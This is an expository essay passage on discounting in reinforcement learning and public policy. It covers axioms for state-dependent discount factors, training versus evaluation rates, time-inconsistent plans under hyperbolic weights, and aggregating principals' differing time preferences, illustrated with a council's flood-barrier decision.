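Pitis asked which preferences a rational agent could have over policies. The agent ranks prospects, each of which combines a starting state with a policy to follow from there. Seven axioms restrict its preferences. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory, which let preferences over gambles be represented by numbers. The fifth requires the agent to ignore differences between policies that could never affect what happens. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires it to rank plans the same way just before an action as just after it. Under the seventh, changes to a policy in the very distant future make almost no difference to its value today.

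Together they imply that the value of taking action a in state s has the form

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(next state)

Here Γ replaces γ, and it can vary with the state and the action. It can exceed 1 for some states and actions, provided that future rewards are still discounted in the long run. The usual constant γ is a special case that the axioms don't require.

Pitis illustrates the difference with a walker on a cliff that has a low, a middle and a high path. Staying on them forever is worth 100, 0 and 50, respectively. The walker can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns plausible values to several routes that include jumps. A model that fits those routes with γ fixed at 0.9 gives the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, so it wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one. Every other constant γ also reverses their order.

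A variable discount is useful for public decisions such as whether to maintain a dam. Suppose the dam has a 5% chance of failing permanently each year if neglected and a 0.1% chance if maintained. At a discount rate of 3%, Γ should be 0.95/1.03 = 0.92 for the neglected dam and 0.999/1.03 = 0.97 for the maintained one. Using a single γ for both would leave out the main benefit of maintenance, unless the designer modeled failure in some other way. Γ here depends on the state of the dam, unlike a discount rate that changes with distance in time.

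The axioms do not support discounting future people's welfare. The seventh is a mild form of impatience, so it already assumes some discounting. The framework also describes a single agent's preferences, and a society first has to combine those of many people.

A further theorem in the paper matters to anyone who inspects a system's settings. For every γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, there is exactly one reward function under which the optimal policy and its value match the agent's true preferences:

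reward for a in s = U*(s, a) − γ × expected U*(next state)

Suppose γ = 0 and the reward for each choice is its entire long-run value under the best policy, U*. At a discount rate of 3%, option A has a present value of 34.3 and option B has one of 57.0. A system that receives these values as immediate rewards will choose B even though γ is 0. Its choices follow a 3% rate, though someone who looked only at γ would think it ignored the future completely. The reverse mistake is also possible, because a γ near 1 doesn't show that a system accounts for late harms if its reward leaves them out.

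Designers can rarely use this trick in full, because it requires knowing the long-run values that the system is supposed to learn. Pitis also warns that the substitute reward can misrank suboptimal policies, which matters if the system never finds the best one.

### The rate for training and the rate for judging

The two discount factors of Jiang and colleagues suggest a sensible division of work. The council sets the rate for judging results, and the engineers may train with whatever γ produces the best results at that rate. A training γ of 0.9 with yearly steps implies a rate of 11%, which is acceptable unless it leads the system to choose A. At the council's 3%, A is worth 40% less than B.

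Jiang and colleagues also put a limit on the damage. If the system knows its environment perfectly, planning with γ instead of the evaluation factor γₑ costs at most

1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)

times the largest possible reward in one step. For factors of 0.99 and 0.9 this is 90, out of a possible total of 100. So the limit gives little comfort when most of the benefit comes late. When the system has to learn about its environment from data, their full bound has a second term, for errors in what it has learned. That term grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate, which is why some intermediate γ usually does best.

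Engineers can look for this value by cross-validation. They divide the records into parts, train a policy with each of several values of γ on some of the parts, and test each policy on the rest using the evaluation factor. Jiang and colleagues found in their experiments that this method came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data, but they caution that a small test set can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

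Long-term public problems add a difficulty that those experiments didn't have. At 3% a year, the first ten years hold only 26% of the total weight of an endless stream of benefits, and it takes about 100 years to reach 95%. A ten-year simulation would give option B a score of zero. The engineers must either simulate a century or estimate the value of the simulation's final state, and nobody has a century of relevant records for most policies. Scarce data then favours a low training γ where late benefits matter most. The council might reasonably accept a short-sighted policy if the model can't reliably predict later decades. But it should know that the policy is short-sighted mainly because too little is known about those decades, which better data could fix, rather than because of the council's 3% rate.

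A useful specification would therefore state the evaluation rate per year, the length of a step, the training γ and what the reward measures. An outsider who knows only the training γ can't tell what the system is meant to achieve.

### Language models count tokens

When engineers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a step is usually a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model often receives its reward at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A γ below 1 then makes a long correct answer worth less than a short one. With γ at 0.9999, the discounted reward is 0.95 for a correct answer of 500 tokens and 0.82 for one of 2,000 tokens.

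*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this effect deliberately to shorten models' reasoning. The aim is a Blackwell-optimal policy, which here means the shortest answers among those most likely to be correct. If γ is too low, training produces shorter but less accurate answers. Suppose a 100-token answer is right 90% of the time and a 2,000-token answer is always right. With γ at 0.9999, the short answer scores 0.89 and the long one 0.82, so training favours the short one. With γ at 0.99999, the scores are 0.90 and 0.98, so training favours the long one.

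This calculation does not depend on when the consequences occur. "Build the barrier" and "resurface the roads" take about the same number of tokens, although the barrier's benefits arrive in 60 years and the roads' by spring. Converting a language model's γ to an annual rate, with each step lasting as long as it takes to write a token, would give an enormous number that measures only the penalty for a longer answer.

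The conversion would become meaningful if a language model ran the reservoir, made one decision a day and received a reward for each day's results, with γ applied from one day to the next. A developer might well use one discount factor between tokens and another between days, and only the daily factor could meaningfully be compared with the council's 3%.

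## Changing rates and plans that are later abandoned

A constant discount factor keeps plans stable. If the reservoir system applies the same γ to every step of delay, Saturday's water counts for γ times as much as Friday's, whether the system decides on Monday or on Friday. Uncertainty about growth or disagreement among residents can justify a discount rate that falls as the delay grows, but such a rate may not keep plans stable. The council could then make a plan, learn nothing new, and still abandon it when the time comes to act. A planner is time consistent if it would not abandon a plan without learning something new.

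### A reversal without news

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Robert Strotz (1956) imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over the coming years and may revise the plan at any time. He separated two reasons for giving a date extra weight. Champagne on 26 September may matter more because it is the drinker's birthday, or because the date is close. The birthday gives no reason to change the plan as it approaches, but the date's closeness can, because it changes every day.

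Psychologists often describe the choices of people and animals with a hyperbolic weight, 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose k is 0.1 and t is in years. A reward of 100 now is worth more than 120 in five years, which is worth 80 today. But if both rewards are 20 years further away, the larger one is worth more.

| Year of decision | Value of 100 in year 20 | Value of 120 in year 25 | Preference |
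|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 34.3 | Wait for 120 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | Indifferent |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | Take 100 |

The person plans to wait, changes their mind after year 5, and takes the 100 in year 20. Waiting five years for the extra 20 earns 3.7% a year. The hyperbolic weight amounts to a discount rate of 3.1% a year between years 20 and 25 but 8.4% over the next five years, so that return is high enough when the 100 is 20 years away but too low when it is available immediately. Someone with a constant rate would always wait if the rate were below 3.7% and never wait if it were higher. Strotz proved that if the weight on a date depends only on how far away it is, people will reliably keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate.

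### The condition for consistent weights

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this result to learning systems whose weights may also change as they age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that a system deciding at time k puts on a reward at time t. The weights are consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

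A later decision may therefore multiply all the remaining weights by the same factor, which doesn't affect the ranking of plans, but it must keep the ratios between the weights the same. If the ratio between two dates changes, the system will rank some pair of rewards on those dates one way at first and the other way later. In the example, 120 in year 25 beats 100 in year 20 only if the later date has more than 0.833 times the weight of the earlier one. The ratio is 0.857 for a decision made in year 0 and 0.667 for one made in year 20.

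Strotz's result is a special case. If weights depend only on how far away a reward is, deciding one step later shifts the whole series of weights by one step. The shifted series can be a multiple of the original only if each weight is the same fraction of the one before, which is ordinary discounting with a constant γ.

Any other series also meets the condition, provided the system keeps it tied to the same dates. For example, a person in year 20 who still used the year-0 weights of 1/3 and 1/3.5 would wait for the 120 as planned.

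### Calendar dates and restarting schedules

Suppose the council adopts a discount rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and 1.5% after that. It can build its flood barrier now for £10 million or in 2056 for £20 million, and either would prevent the £50 million loss in 2086. The net present value is £1.4 million if it builds now and £4.3 million if it builds in 2056, because the schedule applies a rate of only 1.5% over the 30 years between the later cost and the benefit. The council decides to wait.

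If the schedule is tied to calendar dates, the rate from 2056 onwards is 1.5% whenever anyone does the calculation. The prevented loss is then worth £32 million in 2056, so the council builds the barrier. If the schedule restarts at every decision, the council of 2056 discounts the next 30 years at 3.5%. The prevented loss is then worth £17.8 million, less than the cost, so the council cancels the barrier.

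A public agent that replans daily would probably restart its discount schedule each time, even if nobody had chosen that. Declining schedules normally count years from the date of the appraisal, so planning software that treats today as year 0 restarts the schedule every day. In this example, the agent would abandon the barrier in about 2050, even though nothing relevant had happened. To avoid this, its designers would have to store the original start date and use it in every later calculation.

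A rolling planning window causes a similar problem. Lattimore and Hutter describe a system that counts only rewards in the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it waits forever and earns nothing. Programs that play chess-like games also look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious failures seem rare there, presumably because few games reward this kind of waiting. Maintenance that a council can always put off for another year looks more like their example.

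They also proved that the loss from changing plans, judged by the system's original weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in the weights from one decision to the next. Rounding errors in a constant γ therefore do little harm. The guarantee is weaker for a schedule that shifts every day, because small changes can add up over decades.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested the theory with a small simulation. At every step, the system could take 4 points immediately or continue along a six-step route that paid 1,000 at the end. They tried eleven settings of the hyperbolic weight. With one setting, the system planned at every one of the 200 steps to take the 4 points once more and then start the route. It never started the route and earned 792 points, compared with 33,000 for always following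 it. The other ten settings produced no inconsistent actions, since changing weights reverse a choice only when the options are fairly close in discounted value.

Tying weights to dates also has a drawback. Lamont and colleagues also tested a weight that declines with the system's age and satisfies the consistency condition. The system took only small rewards for about 100 steps, then gradually switched to the large ones, and earned 15,412 points without departing from its plans. Similarly, under the dated schedule, the council would discount the near future at 3.5% in 2026 but at 1.5% in 2056. Residents in 2056 might reasonably ask why their road repairs are discounted at a lower rate than their parents' were.

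### Three ways to deal with a foreseeable reversal

A planner with inconsistent weights can follow its current preference each time it decides, plan around what its future selves will do, or commit them to its current plan. These three approaches lead to quite different results for the council with the restarting schedule.

| Response | What happens | Net value, judged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the current preference | Plans to build in 2056, then cancels | £0 |
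| Plan around the later council | Builds now | £1.4 million |
| Bind the later council | Builds in 2056 | £4.3 million |

The first response is called naive because the planner wrongly expects to carry out its plan. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) illustrates this response with a smoker who always intends to quit later and never does.

A sophisticated planner rejects any plan that it knows it will abandon. The council realises that its successor will cancel, so it compares building now with never building. Formally, each future self is a separate player in a game, and the planner looks for a policy that no self would want to depart from when its turn comes. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such a policy exists under fairly general conditions, but there may be several. In their rolling-window example, the selves could agree to collect at every odd step or at every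 even step, and the first self gets 1/2 under one agreement and 2/3 under the other. Lattimore and Hutter see this as a further reason to use consistent weights from the start.

By the standards of 2026, binding the later council achieves the most. The council could do this, for example, by signing a construction contract with a heavy penalty for cancelling. But the council of 2056, using its own weights, would count the barrier as a loss of £2.2 million. A government's later self is a different person, "whoever is in office", as *Being serious about non-commitment* puts it. Binding a successor is harder to justify than binding oneself, and it prevents the successor from responding to news.

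Knowing that a system discounts hyperbolically is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) makes this point about models of human choice, where the modeller has to decide how a person handles their own changing preferences. A council buying a planning system with declining discount rates also has to decide how the system should handle changes in its own preferences.

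### Learning with non-exponential weights

The Bellman update multiplies the value of the next state by a constant γ, so it cannot use a hyperbolic weight directly. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got around this by treating the hyperbolic weight as an average of ordinary ones. For k = 0.1,

1/(1 + 0.1t) = ∫₀¹ 10γ⁹ × γᵗ dγ

The system learns a separate value estimate for each of a limited number of discount factors, then adds the estimates with weights that approximate this integral. The same average arises if a planner does not know the hazard rate. If the hazard rate has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10% a year, the probability of surviving for t years is exactly 1/(1 + 0.1t).

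Fedus and colleagues tested the method on a choice among paths, where longer paths gave larger rewards but exposed the system to a hidden hazard for longer. When the assumed distribution of hazards was correct, the mean squared error in the estimated values was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ. The advantage almost disappeared when the true hazards followed a uniform distribution, with errors of 0.235 for the method and 0.266 for the single γ. In the original test, the system also chose the best path with a well-chosen single γ, although its value estimates for the other paths were inaccurate.

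The hyperbolic system beat a strong standard system in 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained a version that learned the same range of value estimates but acted on a single γ. This version did nearly as well, so the improvement came from learning about several horizons at once and is not evidence that hyperbolic choices are better.

The method also ignores elapsed time. Its policy depends only on the current state, so in effect the discount schedule restarts at every step, as Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. They instead divide the weight on each later date by the weight on the present date, both measured from the original start. This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition, and the resulting policy depends on elapsed time as well as on the state.

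In one simulation by Schultheis and colleagues, a system with hyperbolic weights spends its income at first and invests it later. In another, it first moves to a small reward nearby and later crosses to a larger one further away. With a constant discount rate, the policies do not change over time. Schultheis and colleagues call these switches preference reversals, but the switches are part of the system's plan from the beginning, so it never abandons a plan.

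Algorithms for finding policies that plan around future selves are less developed. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning such policies in continuous time as very limited. In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) study an algorithm that starts with a guess about how later selves will act, finds the best response, uses that response as the next guess, and repeats. They prove that it converges if discounting is strong enough.

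The algorithm can fail when discounting is weak. In Cao and Wang's counterexample, a system pays 2 per step while it remains in a bad state and an extra 4 to leave, and costs in the next step count for half. If later selves will leave at once, waiting costs 2 now plus 6 in the next step, which counts as 3. The total of 5 is less than the 6 it costs to leave now, so waiting is better. If later selves will stay, waiting costs more than 50, so leaving is better. The algorithm switches between these two answers forever, although a stable policy exists in which the system leaves with a probability of about one half at each step. Cao and Wang's guarantee probably would not cover a public agent with daily steps and a rate of 3% a year, because such an agent discounts very weakly from one step to the next.

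A system can also change its horizon without changing its goal. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained a system to combine ten discount factors differently in each state, always aiming for the highest undiscounted total. Across three successive tasks on a grid, it earned 36 to 40 points out of 40. In the third task it always reached the main reward, but in about half the runs it favoured discount factors that perform worse when used alone. The changing horizon is a training aid, like the guidance factor of Jiang and colleagues, and doesn't mean the system now values later rewards differently.

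### When a plan should change

Reversing a plan is a fault if nothing has changed except the passage of time. It is proper if the planner has learned something that would have changed the original plan. A full plan covers such cases in advance. If the plan is to "build in 2056 unless the sea has risen less than expected", a council that cancels for that reason is following its plan.

A switch from patience to impatience is not a sign of a fault on its own either. Suppose a reward grows by a fixed amount each year and the discount rate is a constant 5%. Tannira and Bettencourt show that the best policy is to wait until year 20 and collect, because after that the reward grows by less than 5% a year. Someone comparing the system's choices in years 10 and 25 might suspect inconsistent discounting, even though its rate never changed.

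The choice between 100 in year 20 and 120 in year 25 depends on where the hyperbolic weight comes from. If it comes from pure impatience, the reversal in year 20 reflects no new information. If it comes from an unknown hazard averaging 10% a year, surviving for 20 years is evidence that the hazard is low, and the estimate falls to 3.3% a year. The chance of surviving another five years is then 86%, so the 120 is worth 103 and the person should keep waiting. Restarting the weight in year 20 would favour the 100, but it would ignore that evidence, and would be right only for a new project with an unknown hazard of its own.

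The council's schedule needs similar treatment if its 1.5% rate for later years reflects the possibility of slow growth. If growth turns out to be fast, the council of 2056 should use a higher rate and may be right to cancel the barrier. A schedule fixed in 2026 would wrongly prevent this, while a restarting schedule would raise the rate to 3.5% even if growth had been slow. The agent should therefore recalculate the schedule from what it has learned, keeping the council's δ and η unless the council changes them.

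A newly elected council may change δ because its members hold a different view of what later residents are owed. If the barrier plan then no longer passes, the agent is not at fault. It should follow the new instruction and report that the change in δ, not new evidence about the barrier, is the reason.

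## Combining the time preferences of people who disagree

The council has so far used a single δ, but its residents disagree about what δ should be. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which 86.5% of the variation in patience was within countries rather than between them. Even an AI system that serves one country therefore needs a rule for combining its principals' different discount rates.

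### How averaging produces a reversal

Suppose a system gives equal weight to the views of two principals, each of whom discounts welfare at a constant rate. The patient one has a yearly discount factor of 0.99, or a rate of 1.0%, and the impatient one has a factor of 0.93, or a rate of 7.5%. The system averages the present values they calculate.

| Reward | Patient principal | Impatient principal | Average |
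|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit now | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 units in year 10 | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 1 unit in year 50 | 0.605 | 0.027 | 0.316 |
| 1.3 units in year 60 | 0.711 | 0.017 | 0.364 |

The patient principal always prefers to wait ten years for 1.3 units instead of 1, and the impatient one never does. The average of their valuations is higher for 1 unit now than for 1.3 units in ten years, but higher for 1.3 units in year 60 than for 1 unit in year 50. The impatient principal puts so little value on anything 50 years away that the patient one's preference determines which option has the higher average.

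If the system keeps averaging with equal weights, it will initially plan to wait until year 60 for the larger reward, but in about year 38, when the smaller reward is 12 years away, it will switch to the smaller one. The system is time inconsistent, although both principals are consistent and nobody has learned anything new.

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied the same kind of averaging to the answers of 2,160 economists. The name comes from the gamma distribution, a skewed curve that can describe a spread of positive rates. If the rates have mean M and standard deviation S, the effective discount rate for year t is

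M / (1 + tS²/M)

If the gamma distribution has a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%, the rate falls to 1.9% after 50 years and 1.2% after 100. It eventually approaches zero, because a gamma distribution always includes some rates close to zero. For the two principals, it falls only to the lower of their rates, 1.0%.

This averaging is reasonable if the economists disagree about values. But if they are estimating the same fact, such as a future market return, their errors partly cancel. The true rate is then less uncertain than the spread of their answers suggests, and the effective rate should fall more slowly.

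### Why a compromise rate fails

The system could avoid the reversal by using a constant discount factor between those of the two principals, such as 0.96. But it would then reject some plans that both principals want. In the next table, plan A changes nothing, while plans B and C raise welfare now and in year 20 but lower it in year 10.

| Plan | Now | Year 10 | Year 20 | Value at 0.93 | Value at 0.96 | Value at 0.99 |
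|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +44 | −135 | +100 | +2.1 | −1.6 | +3.7 |
| C | +51 | −135 | +86 | +5.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Both principals prefer B to A, the impatient one mainly for the early gain and the patient one mainly for the late gain. At a discount factor of 0.96, the loss in year 10 outweighs both gains.

Jackson and Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011, final version 2015) that a group whose members have different discount factors cannot compromise between them and still meet three conditions. The group must prefer one consumption stream to another whenever every member does (unanimity), its ranking of two streams must stay the same when both move to a later date, and it must ignore years in which the streams are identical. A group can meet all three only by adopting one member's discount factor and ignoring everyone with a different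 one, a rule economists call dictatorial. The proof assumes that everyone shares the same consumption stream and discounts at a constant rate, and that the group ranks streams with a smooth utility function.

Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) gives a related result for what Jackson and Yariv describe as the case where people each have their own consumption. A group that respects unanimity can be time consistent and ignore the past only under strict conditions, one of which is that it adds up individual utilities with fixed weights. For the group's ranking of consumption streams to also stay the same when the streams move to a later date, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

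The conflict disappears in very simple choices. Jackson and Yariv note that an average discount factor works if there are only two dates, or if each option is a single payment at a known date. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that the conflict returns when the date of a single payment is uncertain, as it is when a public agency chooses which research projects to fund.

Voting does not resolve the conflict either. Suppose a third principal has a factor of 0.96. B then beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C. The principal in the middle does not settle the outcome, and a system that held successive votes on the plans could end up with any of the three, depending on the order. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist whenever no majority shares a discount factor, provided that people have the same tastes and can choose among a wide enough range of streams.

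The paper also reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects chose payments on three dates for people to whom the experimenters had assigned different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% met the paper's definition of time consistency.

### What each way out gives up

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency is too strict because it includes time invariance, meaning that the group ranks future streams the same way whenever it decides. The laboratory subjects made each choice only once, so the experiment could not show whether they would abandon a plan.

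A group that gives up time invariance can stay consistent by changing the weights on its members. If member i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor γᵢ, the weight after τ years must be proportional to

wᵢ × γᵢ^τ

The patient principal's share of the weight then rises from 50% to 65% after 10 years and to 96% after 50 years. In year 50, the system still prefers to wait for the 1.3 units, as planned. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) had already shown that a group can be time consistent even if its members have different discount factors.

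Millner and Heal defend the changing weights with a story about twin sisters who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each sister half. Ten years later, the impatient sister has spent much more of her share than the patient one. A planner who applied equal weights again at that point would take some of the patient sister's savings and give them to her twin. Most people would find that unfair, because the impatient sister has already enjoyed her money.

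The same weights can have harsh results over longer periods. If each principal consumes separately and welfare is the logarithm of consumption, the efficient plan gives the patient principal 96% of consumption in year 50 and 99.8% in year 100. Pakhnin notes that the most patient person eventually gets everything, even if the difference in patience is tiny, and therefore considers efficiency a problematic standard here. The impatient principal might accept this plan in return for more consumption early on, but people born in year 100 would get nothing in exchange.

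Another option is to keep equal weights and plan for the reversal, as *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) proposes. The two principals would then plan from the start to take 1 unit in year 50, although their average view today favours waiting.

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, keep a constant discount rate and weaken unanimity instead. Their planner must follow a unanimous view only if every later generation shares it. In their model, each generation lives for one period and cares about its own and its descendants' consumption, but not about the past.

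Suppose everyone multiplies welfare by 0.7 for each generation of delay, and the planner uses 0.8. The planner can get 0.8 by adding up the preferences of all generations, with a weight of 1 on the present one, 0.1 on the next, 0.08 on the one after, and so on. The next generation's consumption then counts for 0.7 through the present generation's preferences and 0.1 through its own, which adds up to 0.8. A planner with a factor of 0.6 would need a weight of −0.1 on the next generation, which means counting its wishes against it. A planner who gives no generation a negative weight must therefore be at least as patient as the people it serves.

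When people have different discount factors but the same tastes, the planner only has to be more patient than the least patient of them in the long run. Feng and Ke prove that when tastes also differ, as they normally do, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person over a long enough horizon. For the two principals, this means a rate of pure time preference below 1.0% a year. Feng and Ke see their result as support for a rate near zero, but the result also allows the planner to overrule everyone alive.

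Feng and Ke also summarise three rules from 2018 work by economists Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique. Under one rule, the group prefers a stream only if it is better at every discount rate. This favours no single rate but leaves many choices undecided, including the one between 1 unit now and 1.3 units in ten years. Another rule averages the weights that different constant rates give to each date, which leads to the reversal described above.

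The remaining rule evaluates each stream at the discount rate that makes it look worst. Suppose the council applies this rule to present values, using its two principals' factors for money. At 0.93, the flood barrier's £50 million benefit in 60 years is worth only £0.6 million today, so building it for £10 million looks like a loss. But if the analyst enters the flood as a £50 million cost of not building, the worst factor is 0.99, which makes that cost £27.4 million today, and the barrier looks cheap. The council's decision would depend on whether the analyst recorded the £50 million as a benefit of building or a cost of not building.

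### Rewards that depend on the past

An engineer who wants a learning system to serve several principals might give it the sum of their rewards and a single discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that this cannot represent principals with different discount factors. The proof rests on four conditions:

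- Each principal's preferences, and the group's, obey the usual axioms of expected utility theory.
- Each principal and the group rank plans the same way just before an action as just after it.
- If every principal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
- The method works for any combination of preferences, and every principal has some influence.

The indifference condition is weaker than unanimity. Pitis chose it so that the group can count some people's wishes negatively, such as a sociopath's.

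According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, the conditions on expected utility and indifference make the group's value a weighted sum of the principals' values, with weights that are the same in every situation. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two principals' values from the next step onwards. If the system discounts each principal's future and then adds, the future counts for

0.99 × w₁V₁ + 0.93 × w₂V₂

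If it adds first and then applies a group factor γ, the future counts for

γ × (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

Both calculations have to rank every plan the same way, so γ would have to equal both 0.99 and 0.93. Letting γ vary with the state and action does not help, because the two principals' factors would still have to match in each situation. The group's reward therefore cannot depend only on the current state and action.

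Pitis illustrates the problem with a system that can work or play at each step. Playing earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 for future play, and working earns 0.3, with a factor of 0.9 for future work. Playing forever is worth 1.00 and working forever 3.00, but playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20. The system therefore plays first, planning to work afterward. At the next step it faces the same choice, so it plays again and ends up playing forever. To follow the best plan, it must record that it has already played.

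The proposed fix stores one extra number per principal, the principal's current weight. After every step, the system multiplies this weight by γᵢ/γ, the principal's discount factor divided by the group's. When the factors are constant, this gives the same weights as Millner and Heal's formula. Storing the complete history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

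If the discount factors are constant, the system can set each principal's weight knowing only how much time has passed since the start. It needs more information if the discounting depends on events. For instance, if a dam failure would end one principal's benefits but not another's, the weights depend on how well the dam has been maintained.

Engineers could easily lose these weights when they replace the system's software. After 20 years, the patient principal has 78% of the weight. If the new software starts again with equal weights, that share falls back to 50%, and the system may abandon plans that both principals' original preferences supported.

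The method also has a drawback for principals who disagree about facts, because Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Pitis suggests applying the system's own probabilities to everyone's preferences, which makes sense if the system is better informed. But if a resident thinks floods are more likely than the system's model predicts, the system would disregard that belief before weighing anyone's preferences.

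### When one generation replaces another

Time consistency gives the people who set the initial weights control over everyone who comes later. If half the residents are still impatient in 2076, the weights set in 2026 will give them only 4% of the influence. Millner and Heal accept that the case for changing weights is different when the people change. In their example of a nation that discovers oil, each generation decides how much to extract according to its own mix of views. They present this as a likely description of politics, not a recommendation.

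Pitis considers the loss of control a strong reason not to rely on time consistency over long periods. Giving every future generation a positive weight from the start does not help much, because if there are infinitely many generations and welfare is bounded, some finite number of early ones will still effectively decide.

As a compromise, Pitis proposes historical discounting, which gradually replaces old weights with those of the current principals:

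new weight = m × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − m) × current principals' weight

The original weights still apply when m is 1, while every generation starts afresh when m is 0. In Pitis's test, preferences shift over the first ten steps until the principals want the system to play only once every ten steps.

| m | What the system does | Value to the first generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
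| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With m at 0.9, the first generation keeps 97% of the value it could have had, and later generations get the occasional play they want. The first generation loses little because it barely cares about distant steps. A principal with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 puts 37% of the total weight on years after the first hundred, so it would lose more by handing over control.

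Historical discounting also makes the choice of the group factor γ important. Pitis leaves γ open as a normative question and mentions the highest individual factor as one possible choice. In the original fix, γ only rescales all the weights together, so it does not affect which plan the system prefers from a given point. With historical discounting, γ affects how quickly old weights fade, so an engineer who picked it for convenience would unknowingly redistribute political influence. Suppose every generation is equally split between factors of 0.99 and 0.93, and m is 0.95 a year. After 50 years, the impatient half has 32% of the influence if γ is 0.99, but 16% and falling if γ is 0.93.

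### Choosing a policy without choosing a rate

The council could also leave the disagreement unresolved and look for a policy that is not very bad by anyone's standards. Building the barrier is £9.4 million worse than not building it for the principal with a discount factor of 0.93, but £17.4 million better for the principal with a factor of 0.99. A council using the minimax-regret rule, which minimises the largest possible mistake, would therefore build it.

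DeCanio and colleagues used this rule to reach their 2% discount rate for climate policy, comparing 42 combinations of discount rate and climate model. The chosen policy had a largest regret of 0.27 in the model's units. For policies designed with the same climate model but other discount rates, the largest regret was 0.51 at 1%, 0.92 at 3% and 5.13 at 7%. Making no emission cuts had a largest regret of 44. The rule gave 2% under all nine combinations of cost and damage assumptions, and in seven of them warming peaked below 2°C whichever climate model was right.

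DeCanio and colleagues hope that people with incompatible values could accept such a policy, because it limits how far the outcome falls short for any of them. But the rule ignores how many people hold each view, and extreme views can decide the result. If the patient principal's factor were 0.98 instead of 0.99, not building the barrier would be only a £4.9 million mistake, and the rule would reject the barrier. Residents who want it therefore have a reason to exaggerate their patience. The climate result also depends on the lowest rate DeCanio and colleagues used, which was 1% because their model has no solution at zero.

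The study assumes that the planner commits to a path at the start and does not update it, so it also does not show that a later planner would keep to the chosen policy.

### People who are not yet born

A survey of principals can reach only living people. Brody and Hughston write that "the future has no vote" and that people alive today must act fairly on its behalf. Economists disagree about whether acting fairly means including future people's preferences in the calculation. Feng and Ke list Ramsey and Arrow among those in favour, and Stephen Marglin among those who think a government should reflect only the preferences of people now living.

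In one approach described by Millner and Heal, the planner adds up the lifetime welfare of all people, whenever they are born, and disregards how much the living think their descendants' welfare should count. Each person's impatience still affects how the planner values the timing of benefits within that person's life. The planner must make a separate ethical choice, without a vote, about how much weight to give each generation.

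Feng and Ke instead include future people's own preferences over time, which requires guessing what those preferences will be. They mostly assume that children inherit their parents' discount factors and tastes. An AI system would need a similar assumption, made on behalf of future people who could not object to it.

Future people can also be included without having much influence. Feng and Ke's conditions require only that every generation has some weight. In the earlier example, a planner who used a discount factor of 0.71 instead of 0.8 would satisfy these conditions while giving the next generation 1% of the present generation's weight.

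Whether the council builds its barrier can depend on the size of that weight. Suppose every living resident applies a yearly factor of 0.96 to money. The prevented loss is then worth £4.3 million today, so the residents unanimously oppose spending £10 million. Residents in 2076, with the same factor but only ten years from the flood, would value the barrier at £33.2 million and pay none of its cost. A planner who adds the two valuations should build the barrier if the later one gets more than about 17% of the weight of the present one. The council has to set that percentage because the people of 2076 can't negotiate it.

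## The rates governments prescribe

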